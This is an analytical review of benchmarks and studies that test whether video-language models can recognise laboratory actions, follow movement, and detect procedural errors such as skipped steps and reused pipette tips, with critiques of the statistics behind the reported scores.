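The highest task scores are weak evidence of perception. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right operation 63.4% of the time without seeing the video, probably because it could infer the usual operation from the equipment named in the question. Video raised the score by only nine points. The score for tool recognition with video is much lower, but most of the improvement over guessing comes from the images.

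The operation result is a concern for a bench assistant because people who make mistakes are often departing from the usual action. A model that relies on what usually happens will tend to describe the correct action instead of the mistake.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of video frames they gave three smaller models for the questions about whole experiments. All three scored close to zero without frames. MiMo-VL and Kimi-VL kept improving up to 256 frames, while InternVL3.5-8B peaked at about 128 and then declined. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, because the first two models were trained on long videos and InternVL3.5 mainly on still images with text.

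### When longer reasoning leads away from the footage

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt their scores in ExpVid. It raised the score of MiMo-VL-7B, a small model, from 43.9% to 64.8% on putting steps in order and from 18.5% to 24.9% on identifying the missing step. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on operations from 80.8% to 74.4%.

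Xu and colleagues looked at questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without extended reasoning but incorrectly with it. In one video, a chemist inserts a syringe needle into a flask and then heats the flask. Without extended reasoning, the model matched the listed steps to the video and chose the right order. With extended reasoning, it reasoned that heating the flask first would be more efficient and chose an order that didn't match the video.

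This tendency could do more harm at the bench than in a quiz about correct demonstrations. In the medium transfer, a model might report a tip change that never happened, because a competent worker would change the tip before returning to the bottle.

### Questions about why and how much

*SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reason about experiments shown in 241 JoVE films from physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. It has 1,000 questions with ten options each. 370 ask about the principle behind a procedure, 385 ask what would follow from a change or an error, and 245 require the model to take numbers from the video and calculate with them.

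Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.3% overall, with 69.7% on principles, 67.8% on hypothetical changes and 50.6% on calculations. The best downloadable model, a version of InternVL3-78B, scored 38.8%. Without video, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 15.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Graduate students, three from each discipline, averaged 17.4% without reference material, which reflects how specialised the questions are more than how well people see.

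Gemini 2.5 Pro finished almost 18 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next-best model in the main comparison. This lead also needs caution, because Deng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions. The questions were revised in other steps, and human experts checked the final versions, but the wording may still suit Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The calculation questions don't always require reading an instrument. When the narration gave an important value that the film didn't show, the experts added it to the frames as text. But Gemini 2.0 Flash missed on-screen text in one question, which asks why a sample cools in a sealed container above a potassium sulfate solution. The solution keeps the air humid, and a label in the video gave the humidity as 98%, but the model answered that the container kept the sample dry.

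Deng and colleagues examined the wrong answers of two older Gemini models and found visual errors in 70.7% of them, faulty reasoning in 63.3% and missing knowledge in 49.4%, so most wrong answers involved more than one problem. Asking models to reason step by step raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 27.5% to 48.6%, but for most downloadable models it improved calculation while lowering the overall score. Together with the ExpVid results, this suggests that extended reasoning helps most when a model has to work out the answer from what the video shows, and is riskier when the model only has to identify what happened.

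### Models released in 2026

In October 2026, Song, Xu and colleagues published *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 sets of video questions, including ExpVid and SciVideoBench. They drew about 300 multiple-choice questions from each set and ran newer models on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered with one frame and with 32 frames, and both it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered from the text alone. The frames were up to 768 pixels on the long side, much larger than in the original ExpVid test.

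| What the model received | ExpVid | SciVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 24.3% | 10.0% |
| Question and options only | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| One frame | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| 32 frames | 64.5% | 65.0% |

Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash 31 extra frames did not raise its overall score on ExpVid. The two largest groups of questions are about identifying tools and materials, and one image is often enough for that. A model can therefore get a good overall score with very little information about movement, though the result doesn't prove that Gemini 3.5 Flash ignores movement.

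The 2026 scores can be roughly compared with those from 2025 if the sample contains ExpVid's six suitable tasks (the four short-clip tasks, the order of steps and the missing step) in their original proportions. Weighted this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 58% with frames and 42% without. The 2026 scores are about 7 points higher with video and 10 points higher without it. Samples of 300 questions leave an uncertainty of more than five points either way, and the newer scores could be higher entirely because the models guess better from the text. An overall score also can't show whether newer models have become better at finding the missing step.

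The change on SciVideoBench is much larger. The text-only score rose from GPT-4o's 15.8% to 54.0%, while the best score with video hardly changed. Newer models may know more science, and their training data may include the JoVE articles or the benchmark's questions.

The numerical options may also contain a clue. Deng and colleagues made the wrong numbers by adding random noise to the correct one, so the correct number will often lie near the middle. If the noise was symmetrical and nobody changed the numbers afterwards, always choosing the fifth-lowest of the ten would be right about 25% of the time.

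Huang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a different kind of task, rebuilding a laboratory scene from video, as a comparison for their own software, LabWorld. On ten pipetting videos, the outline of the pipette in GPT-6 Astra's reconstruction had an average overlap of 0.156 with the real outline, against 0.501 for LabWorld, where 1 is perfect. A pipette is so thin that a slight shift or tilt removes most of the overlap, so a model could score badly here while correctly naming the tool and the action. But a system needs a precise position to tell whether a tip touched the neck of a bottle.

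### Labelling actions from the worker's own view

An assistant that records ordinary work has to label a continuous, unedited stream of actions. Gabrieli, Espejo Morales and colleagues (2024), in *Activity recognition in scientific experimentation using multimodal visual encoding*, tested this on egocentric video. Sixty people at the bench wore a device that recorded video and the direction of their gaze four times a second. The researchers cut the recordings into four-second clips and labelled each by hand.

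Researchers built two collections of video clips. The first has 6,877 clips of common chemistry work, covering seven actions such as adding liquid, weighing a solid, stirring and taking a measurement with a pH meter. The second has 6,478 clips of people treating semiconductor chips with a developing liquid and rinsing them. It includes three ways of moving the chip in the liquid: in a circle, in a figure of eight and with a puddling motion. The objects look much the same in all three, so a model has to track the hand's movement to tell them apart.

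Without extra training, two general models did worse than chance at recognising the chemistry actions. Video-LLaVA, a VLM from 2023, had an F1 score of 0.03 out of 1, and X-CLIP, which matches a video to a list of labels, scored 0.12. Random labels drawn in proportion to how often each action occurs scored 0.22.

Training made a large difference. The score rose to 0.57 when Gabrieli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on X-CLIP's numerical representation of the clips. A classifier trained on Video-LLaVA's written descriptions reached 0.44, so the descriptions contained useful information even though the model had failed to pick the right label itself.

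Written descriptions worked less well for the three hand motions. The classifier based on Video-LLaVA's text scored no more than 0.30 on the chip collection, while a classifier trained directly on video features scored 0.56. A sentence such as "a person moves a chip in a dish" leaves out the shape of the movement, just as a caption can fail to mention that a tip was not changed.

Gabrieli and colleagues marked where the worker was looking with a coloured circle on each video frame. On the chemistry actions, this raised the score of a model that combined a video encoder with a small language model from 0.52 to 0.61. When a plain classifier was used instead of the language model, adding the circle lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.47. A laboratory that already uses camera glasses might therefore benefit from recording gaze, depending on the model.

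All the models in the main comparison processed a four-second clip in under 2.5 seconds, fast enough to keep up with live work. They are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores aren't a guide to what current models can do. The recordings and labels are public, so others could run a newer model on the same clips.

Even perfect scores on these clips would leave most errors of technique undetected, because the labels are broad. "Add" covers picking up the pipette, drawing liquid, moving it and expelling it. The label is correct whether the worker presses the plunger before or after putting the tip into the liquid. The finer labels of the FineBio recordings capture this difference.

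## Whether models see the movement or infer it from the objects

Object bias means inferring an action from the objects in view instead of from the movement. A model that labels a video of someone transferring medium as "pipetting" may have recognised the movement or only the pipette. Most footage can't show which, because people normally use pipettes for pipetting.

Object bias is a particular problem for error detection because many mistakes involve the same objects as the correct procedure. If a worker picks up the ethanol bottle and puts it down without wiping anything, the same equipment appears in the video as when a careful worker does the task. A model that relies on the equipment would describe the careful version in both cases.

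Researchers can expose a model's bias toward inferring the action from the objects by filming tools used in unusual ways, so that recognizing the objects suggests the wrong action. They can also keep the objects the same and change only the movement.

### Tools put to unusual uses

Goto and Hasebe built CREOLab, published in May 2026, around improvised techniques. They interviewed seven researchers at their company, Toyota Central R&D Labs, and collected 23 examples. They dropped ten that were unsafe, needed unavailable equipment or used a tool for its normal purpose, which left 13 scenarios. In one, a worker sows seeds about 0.2 millimetres wide by drawing them up one at a time in a micropipette. In another, a worker rolls weighing paper into a funnel to pour pellets into a vial.

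The researchers filmed each scenario five times, with zero to four types of irrelevant object on the bench, making 65 videos. These objects often appear alongside the tools in use. For a scenario in which filter paper covers a dish, the researchers added ethanol, a powdered reagent, a beaker and a balance, in that order.

The study used three scenarios to develop the prompts and ten for testing. GPT-5 described each of the 50 test videos ten times in each of two modes, for a total of 1,000 runs. It received a correct list of the objects and their positions in one mode and had to make the list itself in the other.

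Each description started with 100 points. It lost 15 for every essential step it left out, 12 for steps in the wrong order, 10 for a wrong term, 8 for every unnecessary step, and 5 for an incomplete step or an ambiguous term. A description that omitted one essential step and added two that never happened would score 69.

| Model | Names supplied, no extra objects | Names supplied, four extra | Model names objects, no extra | Model names objects, four extra |
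|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| LLaMA-4 | 59.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 35.6 |

With the names supplied, GPT-5 lost 14.4 points between the emptiest and the fullest bench, about as much as one missing essential step takes off the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4.3 points, which could be chance. Sparse frame sampling may have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't explain the decline, because it was the same however many objects were on the bench.

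The errors suggest object bias more strongly than the scores do. In the filter paper scenario, the worker scoops a crystal into a dish with a spatula and then covers the dish. With no extra objects, GPT-5's typical description left out the unusual step, covering the dish. With three extra objects, it also included a "Stir" step that nobody had performed. Goto and Hasebe suggest that the powdered reagent led the model to associate the scene with preparing crystals. When the balance was also on the bench, the description included the worker operating it.

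Misnaming an object could also lead a model to describe the wrong action. In one scenario, weighing paper separates metal samples. When GPT-5 had to identify the objects itself, it called the paper "plastic film" in five runs and "adhesive film" in the other five. Adhesive film would be useless as a separator. Descriptions based on that name typically left out placing the film and instead mentioned applying material from a bowl or pressing down.

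### How much the CREOLab scores can support

Each model graded its own descriptions against a human-written procedure. A lenient grader would raise its own score, so the table is weak evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro describes laboratory work better than Claude Haiku 4.5. LLaMA-4 also received fewer frames than the others. Goto and Hasebe say they did not aim to rank the models.

Self-grading is less of a concern when one model's scores decline between conditions, because the same grader marked every condition. GPT-5's scores on four standard measures of text similarity, which involve no self-grading, also fell when it had the correct names (BERTScore, for example, fell from 59.5 to 55.4). None of the four fell reliably when GPT-5 named the objects itself, perhaps because its names often differed from those in the reference text.

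The 1,000 runs cover only ten scenarios, so they also contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. When GPT-5 was given the objects' names, it lost an average of 3.5 points per added type of object, but the loss varied widely between scenarios. Treating the scenarios as the sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. When GPT-5 named the objects itself, the average loss was 2.1 points and the lower end of the interval was just above zero.

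It's less clear that the model reacted to seeing the extra objects, because the text it received also listed their names and positions. The word "balance" in a prompt about laboratory work could suggest weighing even if the model ignored the video. A test that kept the extra objects in the video but left them off the list would separate the two effects.

CREOLab also has no matching videos of the same tools in normal use, such as filter paper lining a funnel. The 81.8 points for an uncluttered bench therefore don't show how much the unusual use itself lowered the score.

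*Learning to Deny* (2026) comes closer to isolating the bias by testing models on everyday videos that keep the usual objects and setting of an action but leave out the action itself. Models often recognised an action more than 90% of the time when it was present. When it was absent, the best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, correctly denied it in only 51.5% of cases, and most models did so in 20% to 35%. Most were worse at denying an action when nothing replaced it than when people were doing something else in the same setting.

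A bench assistant would need this ability to confirm that a step did not happen. But VideoLLaMA3-7B is a small model, so its score is weak evidence of how well the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would do.

### Clips that differ only in movement

LabProc, a 2026 benchmark, has questions in which all the clips show the same physical state, such as a liquid in the same condition, so recognising the state isn't enough to answer them. The clips come from laboratory videos on YouTube, and the current version tests only the purification of organic compounds.

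*LabProc and Tacit* compares Claude Opus with the Tacit video encoder. Its tasks range from naming the state in a single frame to matching clips by movement. In the matching task, a model sees an anchor clip and must choose which of two other clips matches it.

Tacit turns a clip into 1,024 numbers, which can be fed to a simple classifier or compared with the numbers from other clips. It has no language model. Tacit started as V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder that Meta had trained on more than a million hours of general video, and was then trained further on unlabeled laboratory videos.

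During that training, software hid three-quarters of each clip, using movement to help decide which parts to hide. The encoder had to provide enough information from the visible parts to predict the hidden ones. The prediction target was the numbers that a second copy of the encoder produced for the hidden parts, rather than their pixels, so the encoder could leave out details such as the exact texture of a lab coat. The second copy changed slowly, blending 99.6% of its old values with 0.4% of those from the copy in training at each step, which kept the target fairly stable.

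The developers updated only the last 3 of the encoder's 24 blocks, which hold about an eighth of its parameters. Training took 28 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about $1.30.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder before adaptation | Tacit | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the state in one frame, out of ten | 10.0% | 16.2% | 31.2% | 72.2% |
| Find the error in a change of state, four options with text | 25.0% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 82.4% |
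| Put two moments in order | 50.0% | 43.9% | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| Tell states apart | 50.0% | 50.2% | 57.8% | 73.9% |
| Match clips by movement, Hard set | 50.0% | 60.9% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
| Match clips by movement, Strict Hard set | 50.0% | 60.6% | 66.7% | 57.6% |

Claude Opus was far better than Tacit at naming states, where knowledge of chemistry and equipment helps. Its lead was smaller on error detection, probably because much of the information needed was in the text. Before adaptation, the encoder could hardly name a state, yet it found the error 75.3% of the time. On the Strict Hard set, Tacit led by nine points.

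Some evidence suggests that predictive encoders do well on movement. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that only encoders trained by prediction changed their output in a meaningful way when a video ran backwards, distinguishing "pushing" from "pulling". The direction had little effect on the output of encoders trained by other common methods.

### A lead of about three items

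The *Tacit* model card attributes the reversal to a structural weakness of VLMs, but the published percentages suggest that the test was very small. The smallest Strict Hard set that fits the scores has 33 items, with 22 correct answers for Tacit, 20 for the encoder before adaptation and 19 for Claude Opus. At that size, Tacit's nine-point lead over Claude Opus would be a difference of three items.

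Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about −14 to +32 points for Tacit's lead on the 33 items. Tacit and Claude answered the same items, so an item-by-item comparison would be more precise. But the evidence would be weak even in the best case for Tacit, where it correctly answered every item that Claude did and three more. If the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same one about one time in four.

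A set of 66 items would fit the percentages equally well. The interval would then be about −7 to +26 points, which still includes zero.

The Hard set results suggest the same. The scores are consistent with a set of 46 items, of which Tacit got 32 right and Claude got 31. If the Hard set includes the Strict Hard set, Claude led 12 to 10 on the other 13 items.

Flipping a coin would match or beat Tacit's score of 22 out of 33 about 4% of the time, and Claude Opus's score of 19 about 24% of the time. This is modest evidence that Tacit can match clips by movement, but Claude Opus's Strict Hard result doesn't show whether it can.

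Tacit's results on other tasks are also evidence against a strong ability to read movement. *labproc-tacit*, the project's code page, lists a score of 54.7% on the pure-motion part of the task of telling states apart, up from 50.0% before adaptation. When the physical state stayed the same, the encoder could barely put moments in order before adaptation and could not do so afterwards. Kendall's tau for this ordering, which is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order, fell from +0.048 to −0.062.

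The developers released the version of Tacit from the fourth of seven passes through the training videos, and their code includes scripts that score the version from every pass on each task. If they used those scores to choose which version to release, its results will be somewhat too high, and a gain of two items over the original encoder could easily come from that choice.

One person labelled the data for the state, ordering and discrimination tasks, so nobody can tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. The model card lists the comparison model as "Claude Opus", without a version. Anthropic released several models under that name in 2025 and 2026, so its score can't be tied to a date or assumed to hold for Claude Fable 5.2.

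### Reversed clips and matched pairs

General tests of motion are much larger than LabProc's hardest set. Their videos show everyday events, but the controls are better.

Playing a clip backwards keeps the same objects and frames and changes only the order of the frames. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) used 212 three-second clips, each shown forwards and backwards. The clips included falling objects, people walking and hands dividing or adding material. People identified the direction correctly 89.2% of the time. GPT-5 scored 56.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored up to 61.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

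Showing models more frames barely helped. GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% at four frames per second and 60.6% at 30, which was every frame in the video. Many models also strongly favoured one answer. GPT-4o labelled 87% of the clips as playing forward, as if it were judging whether the event was plausible rather than using the order of the frames.

Errors on reversed clips in another benchmark showed the same tendency. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), models gave the answer that fits the forward version on only about 30% of reversed clips. But six of the seven models, when they were wrong, chose that answer about twice as often as they would have if their errors were random. One such error was answering "being constructed" for a reversed construction video, which shows a building coming apart.

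This has a close parallel at the bench, because a video of someone emptying a pipette, played backwards, looks much like one of someone filling it. A model that can't tell the two apart can't follow where the liquid went. Some bench movements, such as mixing by pipetting up and down, would be a poor test because they look similar in both directions. People identified the direction of such repetitive movements only 61.1% of the time, so Matta and colleagues left them out.

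*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of separately recorded videos with the same objects and setting. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers switch between the videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would succeed 6.3% of the time. People succeeded on 98.2% of the 600 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro on 48.2% and GPT-5 on 46.3%.

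These scores rule out the simplest version of object bias, in which a model uses only the objects. Both videos show the same objects, so the objects give a model no basis for choosing which answer to switch. GPT-5's score fell to 3.0% when Li and colleagues shuffled the frames, and was 4.5% with a single frame. GPT-5 therefore used the order of the frames, but not reliably enough to solve half the pairs.

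GPT-5 did best on pairs about what happened, solving 58.3%, but solved only 32.4% of pairs about how it happened, such as how fast or how forcefully. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.5% and 37.3%, respectively. Much of good pipetting falls into the second, harder group. For example, a plunger that snaps back can draw air into the tip, even though the pipette, liquid and action are the same as when it rises slowly.

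Sparse frame sampling explains part of the weakness but leaves most of it unexplained. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 56.2% at five frames a second, then fell back to 49.7% at ten. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of very brief events, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame a second and 36.3% at eight.

### What newer models gain from motion

The best models now recognise specialised actions about as well as people without training in the field. For *VideoNet*, Yadav, Salehi and colleagues (2026) collected clips of 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including sports, crafts and medical examinations. Models had to choose among four actions that look alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 68.0% and non-experts scored 68.5%.

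Yadav and colleagues also asked models a yes-or-no question about the action in a video, showing them either the whole video or only its middle frame. The GPT models clearly benefited from the whole video, while the small open models they tested gained little. A finding of object bias in a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

Example clips helped people much more than models. People who had a written definition of an action improved from 69.1% to 82.7% on the yes-or-no questions after seeing three examples of it. GPT-5.4 improved from 72.4% to 76.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.0% to 67.2%. A supervisor can often teach someone a movement by showing it a few times, but showing a model a correct transfer may not have the same effect.

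Models' perception of motion can also improve more slowly than their reasoning. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 68.9% on questions about how vehicles and other objects moved, compared with 66.6% for GPT-5 and 86.7% for people. On questions about planning and the consequences of actions, GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%, about the same as people, so a model that gives sensible driving advice may still have misjudged which way a car was moving.

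Other visual skills have improved much faster. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual perception with tasks such as counting and tracing lines, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.4% on telling fine details apart and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. The score on actions and interactions rose only from 50% to 60%, but those percentages are consistent with a set of only ten questions. Because the fine-detail score rose 37 points within one model family, the CREOLab results for GPT-5 can't be treated as a limit on what GPT-6 Astra can do. GPT-6 Astra may now recognise a sheet of weighing paper and still describe the wrong movement, but only a new run on the same videos would show whether it does.

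The way software presents the frames also affects the result. *Motion-as-Prompt* (2026) describes a method that picks frames around important movements and draws the movement onto them. With it, GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% on a benchmark of motion reasoning, 8.9 percentage points more than with evenly spaced frames. How much the same model appears to rely on objects can therefore change with how clearly its input shows the movement.

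### Movement that never reaches the answer

A wrong answer about movement doesn't prove that the model failed to register it. In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this with 164 clips of objects speeding up or slowing down. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small downloadable model. Like other VLMs, it processes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the video in the middle layers.

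The classifier distinguished speeding up from slowing down 84% of the time. When the model itself had to choose, it was right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model contained the information but didn't use it to answer. But in Molmo2-8B, which encodes each frame separately, the same kind of classifier reached no more than 66%.

Luan and colleagues then trained the models on artificial clips in which only the order of the frames reveals the answer. For example, a ball that speeds up and a ball that slows down can pass through exactly the same positions. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly on 90% of the speed clips, and its TimeBlind score, averaged over three training runs, rose from 25.0% to 42.7%.

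To check that the gain came from the order of the frames, the researchers repeated the training with the frames shuffled. The model received the same images, answers and amount of practice, but its TimeBlind score fell slightly instead of rising. Without this control, practice with the question format could have explained the improvement. Any claim that specialised training has taught a model to see bench technique needs the same check.

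## Detecting skipped steps, reused tips and breaches of sterile technique

Most laboratory question sets use films of experiments done properly, so they can't test whether a model detects mistakes. Two research groups have therefore filmed people making errors on purpose, so that the right answer is known. Cong and colleagues filmed cell culture and molecular biology for LabSuperVision, the benchmark they built alongside their LabOS smart-glasses system. Skowronek and colleagues filmed work in a proteomics laboratory, where scientists study proteins on a large scale. Both groups tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

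### How LabSuperVision scores a model

LabSuperVision contains more than 200 sessions, which seven researchers recorded with smart glasses, action cameras and fixed cameras. Most sessions last 2 to 10 minutes, and the longest lasts 45. Each session has an expert-written reference protocol. Five experts then marked where each step starts and ends, noted important materials and quantities, and labelled errors such as breaches of sterile technique.

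A model gets one of two tasks. In the first, it watches a video and writes out the protocol the worker followed, with the quantities and the steps in order. In the second, it lists any departures from the reference protocol and any handling errors. Human experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 scored them separately using the same rubric.

In the LabOS paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at reconstructing the protocol, with 2.86, and the leading models scored about 2 at identifying errors. *Supplementary Methods and Notes*, which accompanies the paper, has a fuller table:

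| Model | Protocol, scored by experts | Protocol, scored by GPT-5 | Errors, scored by experts | Errors, scored by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 1.06 |
| Cosmos-Reason-1 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.93 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

The table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the protocol task as 2.40 instead of 2.86, and neither document explains the difference. Both are below 3, the score for a protocol that captures the general workflow but misses some key steps or details. A 2 means significant omissions or errors in several steps.

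On the error task, a score of 2 means that the model found few of the real errors, or reported several that never happened, and was unreliable overall. A model scores 0 if the video contains errors and it finds none. If the video contains no errors and the model reports none, it scores 5.

Under that last rule, an average of 2 is worse than it sounds. According to the supplement, half the videos contain errors, so a model that never reported an error would score 5 on one half and 0 on the other. Its average of 2.5 would be higher than that of any of the four models. The supplement also lists only 36 errors in 242 videos, so at most 15% of the full collection can contain one. With that share of errors, the same model would average about 4.3. It would score below GPT-4o's 2.03 only if about 60% or more of the scored videos contained errors. The four models therefore probably reported many errors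 that nobody had made.

The scores also seem to rest on very few videos. All eight expert averages are multiples of one-thirtieth, after rounding, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Each average probably comes from about 30 scores, such as five experts marking six videos or three experts marking ten. That is enough scores to show that the models did badly, but the gap between 1.97 and 2.03 is too small to be meaningful. The choice of grader matters more. The experts gave Cosmos-Reason-1, an open model from NVIDIA, 2.20 for its protocols, while GPT-5 gave it 0.60.

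### What the staged errors were

The public version of the data lists the mistakes the researchers staged, which *LSV*, the dataset's description page, calls deliberate procedural errors. One table covers the action cameras, and another, which the user YinkaiW uploaded to the data-sharing site Hugging Face, covers the smart glasses. Together they describe 33 mistakes in 26 videos, counting each skipped step separately. Fixed cameras filmed all the mistakes in the action-camera table.

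| Kind of mistake | Fixed camera | Smart glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent, sample or mixture never added | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wash or incubation left out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixing or spinning left out | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other skipped step | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Tip not changed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong liquid, or liquid put in the wrong place | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong volume | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement done badly | 0 | 1 | 1 |

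Nearly two-thirds of the mistakes are skipped steps. In one video, the worker doesn't wash the cells before adding the enzyme that detaches them from the dish. In another, the worker doesn't give the enzyme time to act. The mistakes with liquids are also fairly large events, such as adding three reagents straight to the plate instead of mixing them in a tube.

The only listed error in how a movement is performed is mixing too vigorously. No entry describes a plunger pressed too far or released too fast, a tip held at the wrong angle, or an air bubble in the tip. None describes a tip, lid or glove touching a non-sterile surface. The closest entry to a breach of sterile technique is a failure to change the tip. The description page gives adding reagents in the wrong order as an example of an error, but neither table contains a clear case.

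A model could therefore find every error in these tables and still be unable to judge most of what a supervisor would correct in a novice's pipetting. The videos don't test that skill, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks it either. The public tables may differ slightly from the set that Cong and colleagues scored, since the supplement counts 36 errors instead of 33 and divides them differently between the cameras.

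The labels also appear to miss some mistakes. On 26 September 2025, the fixed camera filmed six preparations of PCR, a reaction that copies DNA. Its table records an unchanged tip in one and a skipped step in another. The smart-glasses table lists six PCR preparations from the same day but records no mistakes. The two cameras almost certainly filmed the same sessions, because the intervals between start times match to within about a second. If these labels were the answer key, a model that noticed the unchanged tip in the smart-glasses video would lose points for a false alarm.

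The page for Cong Lab's downloadable specialised model, *LabOS-VLM-7B*, directs users to a newer version of the benchmark that covers pipette handling better. This version adds 246 short clips, and the model being tested classifies each as correct use, a tip reused in a different liquid, a tip that touched a surface, a dropped tip, a badly fitted tip or another error. Touching a surface now has its own category, but plunger control, tip angle and air bubbles still don't.

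The benchmark's standard report merges these errors into one class. A model could score well by detecting dropped tips while missing many of the touches, so anyone using the benchmark to judge sterile technique would need separate results for each category.

### Skipped steps are easier to catch than badly done ones

Skowronek and colleagues reported their results by type of error. They recorded a scientist making 70 deliberate mistakes in 28 experiments, with 421 steps in total. Their agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, compared each recording with a reference protocol and wrote a laboratory note listing the departures from it. A note took just over two minutes and cost less than a dollar on average.

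The agent found 74% of the mistakes, or about 52 of the 70. It caught 91% of omitted steps, 53% of execution errors and 38% of changes in the order of steps. Only 41% of its error reports were correct, so about 75 were false.

Its overall accuracy was 77%. If each mistake affected one step, 351 of the 421 steps were correct, so an agent that never reported a mistake would have been right 83% of the time. Skowronek and colleagues argue that sensitivity matters more here, because flagging a possible error for review is better than missing a critical one. That is reasonable for a note that somebody checks after the experiment, but less so for an assistant that interrupts the work.

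The false reports also help explain the 91%. The agent received one frame a second, and Skowronek and colleagues attribute most of its false reports to actions too fast for that rate, such as mouse clicks. An agent that reports a step as skipped whenever it doesn't detect the action will catch almost every real omission, but it will also flag steps that the worker did perform. A higher frame rate might remove many false reports without lowering sensitivity to omissions, though the study didn't test this.

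The 38% result for the order of steps is far below the 80%-plus scores that leading models reached on ExpVid's ordering questions. The right answer to those questions was usually the sensible order, which is wrong when a scientist swaps two steps on purpose. The 38% is therefore probably the better guide to how well models would check real work.

The agent was good at recognising common equipment and reading text on instruments and screens. It had trouble telling specialised instruments apart and seeing which well of a plate the scientist was using, and it sometimes described events that never happened. The group had so far written the agent's prompts and tested it in only one laboratory, so scores might be lower elsewhere.

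Research on everyday tasks shows a similar pattern. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review, concludes that video-language models can still detect only departures from a set sequence of steps. Recognising a badly performed step requires finer perception of how well the person carried it out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) reports that VLMs given only the task instructions came within a few points of fully trained methods at finding omitted steps in EgoPER, a set of egocentric cooking videos. A general model may therefore be practical for checking that steps happened, since a laboratory wouldn't have to film and label new training videos whenever it changed a protocol.

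Newer models still make mistakes with laboratory evidence. *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests whether models make sound decisions from laboratory images, analyses the imperfect answers of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to organic synthesis questions. Misreading the evidence and reaching a decision that conflicts with it accounted for 75.8% of the errors. Another 7.3% came from applying a common laboratory rule where the specific case called for something else. Because the benchmark tests judgement from images, it doesn't show how often the same models would miss a skipped step in a video.

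### Keeping track of a pipette tip

A used tip can look just like a new one, so a model can recognise reuse only by linking events that may be far apart in time. In one LabSuperVision video, the worker adds three reagents with the same tip, and the steps begin 14 to 19 seconds apart. The segments that LabOS sends to its model would be too short to show more than one of these steps begin, so the system would need to keep a record of what each tip has touched.

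Such a record could be simple. The software would log each time a tip enters a container, clear the log when the worker changes the tip, and give a warning if a used tip enters a different liquid.

Suppose the model recognises each event 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would detect both entries, and so catch the reuse, 81% of the time. When the worker does change the tip, the software would give a false warning if the model detected both entries but missed the change. This would happen in about 8% of correct changes if the software looked only for the old tip being ejected, and in less than 1% if either ejecting the old tip or fitting a new one cleared the note. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because a hand or the edge of the frame could hide both events at once.

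Neither group separately reports how often models caught unchanged tips. The closest measured results are from *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a camera system that monitors a pipetting robot. The system detected a missing tip in all five trials, but with so few trials, the 95% interval for the true detection rate is 57% to 100%. A missing tip is also much easier to detect than a used one, because a simple rule can flag when an object detector finds no tip.

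The robot study also shows that the choice of frame matters. After dispensing, a tip the robot never filled looks the same from the side as one it filled and emptied, and the VLM tended to classify the transfer as successful. A frame taken while the tip moved from the source to the destination showed whether it held liquid. For video of a person at the bench, this suggests sending the model frames from between the main actions as well as during them.

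The system took about 9.5 seconds to respond. When a robot uses one tip for several wells in a row, that is too slow to prevent contamination of the next well, although the system can still pause the run. A human worker may reach the next container even sooner.

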